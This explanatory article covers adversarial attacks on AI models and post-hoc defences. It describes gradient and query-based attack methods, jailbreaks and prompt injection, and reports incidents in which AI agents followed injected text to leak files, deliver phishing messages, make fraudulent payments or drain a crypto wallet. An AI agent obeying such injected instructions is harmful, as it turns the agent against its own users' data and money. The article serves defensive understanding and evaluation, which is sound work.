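# Post-hoc defences against adversarial attacks: protecting deployed AI models without retraining

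## What is an adversarial attack, and what does a threat model specify?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI model fail by choosing its inputs. An attacker might alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. Or the attacker might hide a sentence in a web page, so that an AI assistant reading the page follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. One remedy is to train the model on attacked inputs until it handles them correctly, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. A post-hoc defence leaves the weights alone and adds something around the finished model, such as a filter on its inputs or a check on its outputs. No known defence stops every conceivable attacker, so a claim that a defence works has to come with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker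 wants, knows and can do.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and picks one label from a fixed set. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers from 0 for black to 1 for white. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and predicts the label with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into confidence scores by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the scores are positive and add up to 1. If there are two labels and their logits differ by 2, the label with the higher logit gets a confidence of 88%.

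Researchers fooled spam filters with altered messages as early as 2004, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the vulnerability was not specific to one network's weights.

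The usual formal definition goes like this. Take an input x, a change δ (the perturbation) and a budget ε. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

- the size of δ is at most ε, and
- the model's prediction for x + δ differs from its prediction for x.

The budget keeps the change small enough that the true label stays the same. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so a new label must be a mistake. The altered input must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Many researchers also require the model to have classified x correctly before the change, though Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that practice varies.

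### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Papers most often measure the size of δ by its L-infinity norm or its L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on the L-infinity norm lets the attacker change every pixel, but each only slightly, while a limit on the L2 norm restricts the overall change but lets the attacker concentrate most of it in one area.

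Digital images commonly store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values.

A small example shows why so little can be enough. Suppose a model separates two labels with a single linear score: multiply each of the 784 pixel values by a weight, add up the results, and answer "A" if the total is positive. Let every weight be 0.1 or −0.1, and let some image score 2. The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each pixel that has a negative one by the same amount. Every pixel now pulls the score down by 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.003. There are 784 of them, and together they move the score by about 2.46. It falls from 2 to −0.46,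 the answer flips to "B", and confidence in "A" drops from 88% to 39%. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white, which can move only one way.)

An adversarial attack does damage because it coordinates the pixel changes so that their effects on the score add up. Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 8/255, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.09.

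Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score shifts by the budget times the average weight times the number of inputs. The total shift therefore grows with image size even if the per-pixel budget stays the same. They attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25, which is much larger than 8/255 but leaves the digits easy for a person to read, raised the error rate to 99%.

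Goodfellow and colleagues also thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but this explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes between a normal image and its adversarial version, and found more bends in that direction than in a random one. The sum above therefore illustrates how tiny changes add up, but is not a full account of real networks. Newer theory covers nonlinear networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights. It proved that, given a fixed number of layers and some technical conditions, a wrong answer very probably lies at an L2 distance of roughly the length of x divided by the square root of the number of inputs.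 This is about the smallest distance possible, and a single step along the gradient can reach the wrong answer. Because these networks are untrained, bad training data cannot be the whole explanation for adversarial vulnerability.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A budget is only one part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The NIST taxonomy uses much the same division.

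The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues group goals by what the attack compromises: availability (the system stops serving its users), integrity (it gives wrong outputs) or privacy (it leaks data or details of the model). For generative models they add misuse, where the attacker wants the model to produce something its owner has forbidden. Adversarial examples are mostly attacks on integrity. They can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker needs one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve.

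*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates an attacker's knowledge, meaning what they can see, from their capability, meaning what they can alter. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Some services return confidence scores, which permit score-based attacks. If a service returns only the winning label, the attacker is limited to label-only attacks, which many papers call "hard-label" or "decision-based". Grey-box cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its weights. A threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the defence, because an attacker who knows how it works can mount an adaptive attack, one designed around that defence.

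Capability covers the size of the budget, the number of queries and the places where the attacker can interfere. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes computing effort. Some attackers can tamper with the training data, which is known as data poisoning. The damage occurs before there is a finished model to protect, so data poisoning is a separate subject.

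Nobody can test a defence without a threat model that limits the attacker. An attacker with no limits could swap the cat picture for a picture of a dog, and every classifier would "fail". Carlini and colleagues write that if a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that stays only within some other limit may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

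### How attackers find the perturbation

With white-box access the attacker can run the machinery of training in reverse. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right label little confidence. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and nudges the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which tells for every pixel whether raising it would raise the loss, and then nudges the pixels so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

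x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Only the sign of the gradient matters, because an L-infinity limit lets each pixel move by the full ε, however small its influence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a final clipping step that keeps the values in the valid range. For the linear model above, FGSM is exactly the attack in the example, and no attack within the budget is stronger.

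A deep network's loss is not linear in its input, so the gradient at the starting image becomes less accurate as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each. After every step, it projects the image back into the allowed budget by clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. It usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. This does not prove it, since there could still be rare points with much higher loss that gradient steps don't reach.

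A black-box attacker cannot see the model's gradients but can search by trial and error. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple score-based attack. The attacker tracks the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The first query adds thin vertical stripes to the image at the full perturbation budget. The attacker then picks a random square patch, shifts its colours to the edge of the budget, and queries the model again. If the margin has fallen, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise discards it. The patches shrink as the search goes on, and the attack ends when the margin drops below zero. Other score-based attacks use changes in the scores to estimate the gradient and then follow it.

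When the model returns only a label, most small changes to the input have no visible effect. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method of attack in this case. The attacker first finds any input that the model gets wrong, however different it looks, such as the original buried in noise. The attacker then searches along the line between that input and the original for the point where the label flips; halving the interval ten times locates it to within a thousandth of the distance. Next, the attacker tries other directions that bring the flip closer to the original, until the change fits the budget or the queries run out. The early Boundary Attack moved along the border between labels at random, while the later HopSkipJump estimates which way the border faces, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search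 Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains. Label-only attacks need more queries because labels carry much less information than scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the number at dozens for strong score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones.

Transfer-based attacks, which *GuidedRay* (2026) lists as a further family of black-box attack, need hardly any queries. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and sends the result to the real target, relying on the carry-over that Szegedy and colleagues had noticed.

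### Adversarial training

The main alternative to a post-hoc defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label of x, and L for the loss. The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change to x that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, a training program runs PGD on each image in a batch, updates the weights on the attacked versions, and repeats this throughout training. The extra computation for PGD is one of the method's drawbacks.

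The robustness of the trained network depends on the quality of the inner attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against FGSM, its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with larger budgets learned to handle the narrow set of examples FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. The min-max formula would give a guarantee if the inner maximum were exact, but PGD only approximates it.

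### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Chatbots and other systems built on language models face other kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. The attacker is the user, and the prompt may be a role-play, a request in a rare language or a string of odd characters found by automated search. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act for the attacker. The user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct prompt injection" for instructions that the user types in to override those of the application's designer. They explain that language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text that should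 count as data can work as a command.

No norm bounds jailbreaks or prompt injections, because there is no original input x for them to stay close to. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes four kinds of attackers: some must make changes nobody can detect, some need only preserve the content, some need only avoid suspicion, and some can submit anything. Jailbreakers belong to the last group. An injected instruction may have to escape a human reader's notice, but it doesn't have to resemble some innocent text. Distance between texts would be a poor guide to changes in meaning anyway, since adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but reverses its meaning.

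Gilmer and colleagues also criticised image research, arguing that defences against small perturbations mostly addressed toy games. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter, for example, can crop the picture or film a television screen. These changes are enormous in any norm, but viewers do not mind them. Carlini and colleagues conceded that the norm-bounded setting matches real threats poorly, but defended it as a minimum test because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Both points seem right, so a good score under a norm budget is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a defence will hold up in a real deployment.

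### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is reported with it. The table below illustrates this with results from Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every row is for the same adversarially trained network, and every attack has an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

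| Attack | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

These figures are from 2017, and the differences between them matter more than their absolute values. Better knowledge of the model alone lowers accuracy under the seven-step attack from 86.0% to 50.0%, and more computation lowers it by another four points. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower it further.

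Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. At the rates in the last row, the model gets 873 of 1,000 images right without an attack and 458 under it. If only the 873 count as attempts, and assuming the attack corrected none of the model's own mistakes, the attacker succeeded 415 times, or 47.5%. If all 1,000 count, the rate is 54.2%. Differences in the goal matter even more, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or objectives. With jailbreaks, somebody also has to judge whether the answer gave the attacker what was wanted, because a reply that begins with "Sure" may contain nothing useful.

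## What harm can adversarial attacks do to individuals and to society?

Adversarial attacks could in principle make a car miss a stop sign, let malware into an inbox, or get an AI assistant to hand over its user's passwords. The evidence for such harms comes in three grades:

- In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model or simulator that they run themselves.
- In a product test, researchers attack something that people actually buy or use.
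- An attack in the wild is the work of someone who wants the result, against a target who has not agreed to it.

Real-world attempts at an attack do not necessarily cause harm. For example, a security company may find a web page designed to carry out an attack, but this does not establish that the page harmed anyone.

Adversarial attacks target AI models, which makes them a different subject from cyberattacks that merely use AI as a tool. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) mentions a case of the second kind, in which a developer with AI assistance took under a week to build VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers.

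### Faces and medical scans

Someone who attacks a face recognition system wants either to pass as another person or to go unrecognised. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a laboratory experiment in which a special pair of glasses fooled such a system, but they doubt that an intruder would rely on it. If a guard stood next to the camera, the glasses would fool only the camera, while a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard too. A stolen phone is a more plausible target, because nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything in front of it. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on the face unlock of Apple's iPhone X.

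The evidence for medical imaging comes from laboratories. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) showed that adding faint noise to an image could make a classifier label a harmless mole malignant. They pointed to billing as a motive, since a diagnosis can decide whether an insurer pays for treatment. The attacker has to alter the image before the model processes it, which is much easier for someone inside the clinic than for a stranger.

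### Altered road signs

An attack on road signs can either stop a car from recognising a real sign (a hiding attack) or make it recognise a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Early tests on commercial cars covered one model at a time, so they gave little idea of how common the weakness was.

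Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They put patterned stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove towards them. Carmakers keep their AI models secret, so the researchers computed the patterns on public substitute models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tried 30 combinations of three published attacks, two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the attacks' original papers.

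Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The published transfer rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. An attack with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the successes, while the attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never worked.

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars stored a sign once they recognised it and kept it until they had driven past, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. A hiding attack against such a car has to work at every moment of the approach. If the car gets ten independent chances to recognise the sign and the sticker has a 90% probability of defeating each one, the sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. Memory makes an appearing attack easier, because a fake sign has to fool the car only once. With a 10% chance at each of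 the ten moments, it succeeds with a probability of about 65%. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for memory, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even for a white-box attacker.

The arithmetic is sound, but memory can't be the main reason the attacks failed on these cars. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car on which two of those attacks succeeded had memory.

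If a driving system's memory of signs makes it easier to plant a fake sign than to hide a real one, needless braking may be a more realistic danger than a missed stop sign. The latest evidence on this comes from a laboratory study. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a test platform for driving systems to measure how often a fake stop sign made a vehicle stop. It found that the vehicle can react earlier when the fake sign works from further away. Attackers might also interfere with the camera. *AD$^2$* (2026) found that disturbing only some of the video frames in a driving simulator was enough to make driving significantly worse.

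Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, so their results are limited evidence about motorways or rain. They also did not test appearing attacks on the cars. Still, none of these studies records an attacker causing a crash on a public road, and a sticker that works on one car in four is an unreliable way to cause one.

### Private data leaked by AI assistants

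An AI assistant puts its own user at risk if it can read private data, reads content from strangers, and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. An injected instruction in a stranger's text can then make the assistant send out the private data. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security whom Poireault quotes, cautions that some attacks need only two of the three conditions.

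Researchers have demonstrated such leaks on many products. Two typical cases appear in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, though the monitor's summaries are machine-written. *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) describes how Zenity Labs used a calendar invitation to take over the assistant in an AI browser. Without any action by the user, the attack could leak files from their computer and passwords from a password manager. Perplexity released patches, but some weaknesses remained in the default settings. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws that Capsule Security found in agent platforms from Microsoft and Salesforce. Text that an outsider typed into a public form could lead to a leak of company data. Both companies patched the flaws.

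Private data can leak even if the user is careful about permissions. In April 2025 Invariant Labs showed that a malicious add-on, disguised as a source of random facts, could get an assistant to send a user's entire WhatsApp history to a stranger. SmarterArticles explains that the add-on misused a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved, so the user had no new permission request to refuse.

An attacker can also use an assistant to deceive its user. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 with an injected instruction in the payment description. When the victim later asks the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and delivers a phishing message inside the bank's own app, where the customer has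 good reason to trust it.

These are all product tests, mostly by companies that sell security for AI systems and gain from alarming results. But the flaws were real, since vendors patched them. New flaws are also found quickly. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

One real-world case involves a large company rather than a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the cloud provider had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said this was part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop.

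### Malware, phishing and fraud

Much of the potential harm to society comes from attacks on the filters that protect large numbers of people from criminals. People have routinely attacked such filters for a long time. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an image that spammers built from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. They also describe people who alter banned pictures and videos until a social network lets them through, sometimes to harass the person shown.

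Phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords or card numbers, also evade machine-learning detectors. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) used 100 real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Some had a blurry logo or a strange background pattern, but nobody can be certain that these features fooled the detector or that the attackers meant them to.

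The best evidence for a more technical malware attack is a test of Gmail by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Thorough scanning is too slow to run on every attachment, so Gmail scans in stages. A quick scan looks for obvious signs of known malware. Software then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, for example one for PDFs. Google used a neural network called Magika for this routing, alongside older tools.

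Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika rather than the specialised scanners, so that a malicious PDF might go to a scanner for Windows programs. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and they also built samples that got through the entire pipeline. They had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to themselves. Google then deployed a defended version. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it 20% of the time.

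The Gmail test also shows how one weakness can affect several services. Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail ran the same ones, which gave any attacker white-box access to part of a production system. Google also uses Magika to route files in Drive, its file storage service, and in Safe Browsing, its protection against dangerous sites and downloads. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the full attack only on Gmail, but an attacker who finds a change that fools Magika already has part of what they need to attack Drive and Safe Browsing.

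A planted web page can reach many AI agents, because every agent that visits it reads the same text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, with the money going to the attacker. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct agents to treat it as the genuine DeBank site. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

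Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 different language models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. Even four vulnerable models could put many users at risk if those models are popular. However, the payments were part of a product test in Zscaler's sandbox, so only the attackers' attempts are evidence of what happens outside testing.

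In October 2026 the security company Barracuda reported prompt injection in real phishing emails (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The email it analysed looked like ordinary internal correspondence but targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a stolen password. If the recipient ignored the attachment, hidden text could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text that told the assistant to list a change of bank details as a priority task, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. The findings show that attackers have tried these methods, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the losses are unknown.

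Such attempts seem to be increasing. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection doesn't mean that an attack succeeded, and better detectors or researchers' own tests could explain some of the rise. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

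### Confirmed damage in 2026

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency through two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the attacker used an encoded message on the social network X to get the agents to transfer 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB. The tokens were worth about $155,000 to $180,000, according to AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit*. The attacker exploited how the agents read the message and did not need a flaw in the cryptocurrency's own code.

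An attack on software developers in February 2026 reached more people but did less harm. Someone got hold of a publishing credential for Cline, an AI coding tool, and released an altered version of the tool. Plushcap's *Post-mortem*, a summary of the company's account, traces the vulnerability to an AI agent that sorted incoming bug reports: a prompt injection in a report could make the agent run an attacker's code. Rescana, a security company, estimates that users downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times. It stayed online for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* states that the altered version contained no malicious code, but the intruder could have used the same route to deliver something much worse.

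In another large loss that month, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of one cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, to a social media user who had asked for a small donation. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) treats this as a malfunction, which is probably right unless the user expected the mistake. But even if this was not an attack, an agent that can lose this much by accident could also lose it to an attacker.

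### Do real attackers need adversarial examples?

Sceptics have long argued that research on tiny perturbations has little to do with actual crime. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make a change nobody could notice, and found no compelling example, although well over fifty papers on defences had assumed roughly that kind of attack.

Stop signs were the usual example in those papers. But someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs also fall over in storms. Malware authors also have no reason to limit themselves to small changes, because a file with a thousand changed bytes is still malware if it still does its damage. Nasr and colleagues agree on this, and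 count changed bytes only as a rough measure of an attack's difficulty.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined data from a commercial phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades.

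Their explanation is that attackers pick the cheapest method that works. Researchers commonly measure an attack's expense by its number of queries, but people's time costs money too. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, and only three of them gave a cost in dollars.

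*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found that academics had staged some of them, which made it unclear who would carry out a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that monitor a network for intruders. An outsider normally has neither access to these systems' gradients nor a way to query them, and simple random changes are a more practical attack.

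This is a strong case, but the empty database search is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that has been fooled usually has no record of it, and the victim sees only the malware. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title. The Gmail test is also a fair counterexample, because evading a specialised malware scanner by hand is laborious, and with Magika's weights on the internet, a standard gradient-based attack on the router was easier. But that attack came from researchers, and there is still no evidence of criminals using gradients.

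### What agents change

Prompt injection closely fits the sceptics' description of a real attack. It is cheap and needs no gradients. The attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it, which cost two cents in the Bunq test. Apruzzese and colleagues found no relevant cases in the AI Incident Database, but it now lists the Cline case.

The sceptics were therefore right about the methods of real attackers. But Apruzzese and colleagues also observed that security teams had not made defences for machine learning a priority. Deceiving an image classifier was usually harder than bypassing it, for example by knocking over the sign, but this no longer justifies neglecting defences for agents. Deceiving the model is the easier way to attack an agent, and the model may have access to an inbox or a wallet.

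Fogel argues that an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of actions. Precautions designed for people can even help the attacker. Some attacks were easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list of those the agent could run without asking.

The confirmed damage is still small, consisting of a theft of less than $200,000 and a software package that turned out to be harmless. Product tests have shown much worse outcomes. The gap may partly reflect the limited powers that many agents still have. Data thefts may also go unnoticed, since a user may see no sign that an assistant has forwarded a file to a stranger. These explanations call for different levels of concern, but there is too little public evidence to tell how much each contributes. The possible damage grows with the agent's permissions. An assistant that can only summarise email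 can mislead its user, who may still spot the false information, but one that can make payments may lose money before anyone reads its output.

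## What makes a defence post-hoc, and what counts as "no retraining"?

A post-hoc defence treats the trained model as a finished part. Call this base model f, so that f(x) is its answer to the input x. The simplest kind of post-hoc defence is a wrapper, which turns the deployed system into

h(f(g(x)))

Here g changes the input before the model receives it, and h changes the output before it is returned. For example, g might blur a photograph slightly, or h might replace any answer whose confidence is below 60% with "don't know". Either function can also do nothing. The weights of f stay the same, so an operator can restore the original behaviour by removing the wrapper. Adversarial training does not fit the formula, because it replaces f with a different model.

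### Where a defence can attach

A defence can also act inside the network, altering the numbers that pass from one layer to the next without changing any weights. If f1 is the first part of the network and f2 the rest, the system becomes f2(k(f1(x))), where k is the defence. This requires more access than a wrapper does, since the operator has to be able to change values inside the model.

The last place to add a defence is around the whole system. An agent's software can require a person to approve every payment, and a service can limit how many queries each customer sends. An approval rule can prevent financial loss when the model is fooled, but it does not make the model harder to fool.

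Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) described an early form of wrapper defence in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. They attacked code2vec, a network that predicts the name of a piece of Java code. It correctly labelled a sorting routine "sort", but when they renamed one variable from "array" to "ttypes", which doesn't change what the program does, it predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. Some of the defences they tried retrain the model. Others, which they called "modular", sit in front of a trained model, look for altered names and mask them.

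The test used only code that the undefended model labelled correctly, so that model's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, is 100 by construction. When the attacker could rename a variable, the model kept its correct answer in only 6% of cases. Masking every variable name raised this to 100% but reduced F1 to 80. Masking only a name that looked out of place gave an F1 of 97.9 and kept the correct answer in 74% of cases. This wrapper did slightly better on both measures than adversarial training, which scored 95.0 and 69% and made training about three times slower. Adversarial training did better against a different attack, which inserts an unused variable, keeping the correct answer in 99% of cases compared with 97% for the wrapper.

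### Four claims behind one phrase

"No retraining" can mean any of the following:

- The base model's weights stay unchanged.
- Nobody has to train a helper model.
- The defence needs no training data.
- The defence works without access to the model's weights or inner layers.

A defence is post-hoc if it leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged. It is training-free only if no helper needs training either. Authors often use one of these phrases as if it implied the others, but a defence can meet almost any combination of the last three claims.

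IG-Defense, for example, does no training, but it needs the training set to work out which parts of the network matter for each class (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024, *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*). DIPDefend fits a new network to each incoming image to reconstruct a clean version, so it needs no data set but does a great deal of training. *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) reports that DIPDefend took 251 minutes to process 800 small images, compared with 1.7 minutes for the paper's own method.

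A purifier built on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps, is harder to classify. An operator can download the diffusion model and train nothing, but somebody had to train it on a large collection of images. That training still matters in practice. Nayak and colleagues warn that trained purifiers can fail badly on images unlike those they learned from. The same paper is inconsistent about which purifiers depend on training data. A table marks one based on image enlargement as "data free", but the text lists it among purifiers that rely heavily on large training sets.

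A guard classifier, a separate model that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs, raises the same issue. The chatbot's weights don't change, but somebody has to train the guard and will probably have to update it when new attacks appear.

The table counts a helper as trained no matter who trained it. Two of its entries, DAD and the latent ensemble, are described in detail below.

| Defence | Base weights unchanged | No helper trained | No training data | No access to the model's insides |
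|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking every variable name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latent ensemble | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IG-Defense, leave-one-out version | Yes | Yes | No (labelled images) | No |
| DIPDefend | Yes | No (one network per image) | Yes | Yes |
| DAD | Yes | No (a detector) | No (unrelated images, unlabelled test images) | No |
| Diffusion purifier | Yes | No (the diffusion model) | No (images for the diffusion model) | Yes |
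| Guard classifier | Yes | No (the guard) | No (example inputs) | Yes |
| R-TPT, a form of test-time adaptation | Yes, but the prompt changes | No (the prompt, for each input) | Yes | No |

### Defences that adapt to each input

Test-time adaptation adjusts some of a model's parameters while the system is in use. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, treat it as a separate category between training-time defences, such as adversarial training, and training-free defences. The survey covers models like CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. To classify a picture, CLIP turns the picture and a caption for each possible label ("This is a photo of a cat") into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the label whose caption embedding is most similar to the picture's.

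Fu and Zhang define test-time adaptation as updating the model's parameters, but their two examples, R-TPT and TAPT, tune only prompts. A prompt, such as the wording around the label, can be represented as adjustable numbers. R-TPT makes several altered copies of the image, tunes the text prompt until the model's answers are more confident, and combines the results from the most reliable copies. CLIP's own weights can stay frozen.

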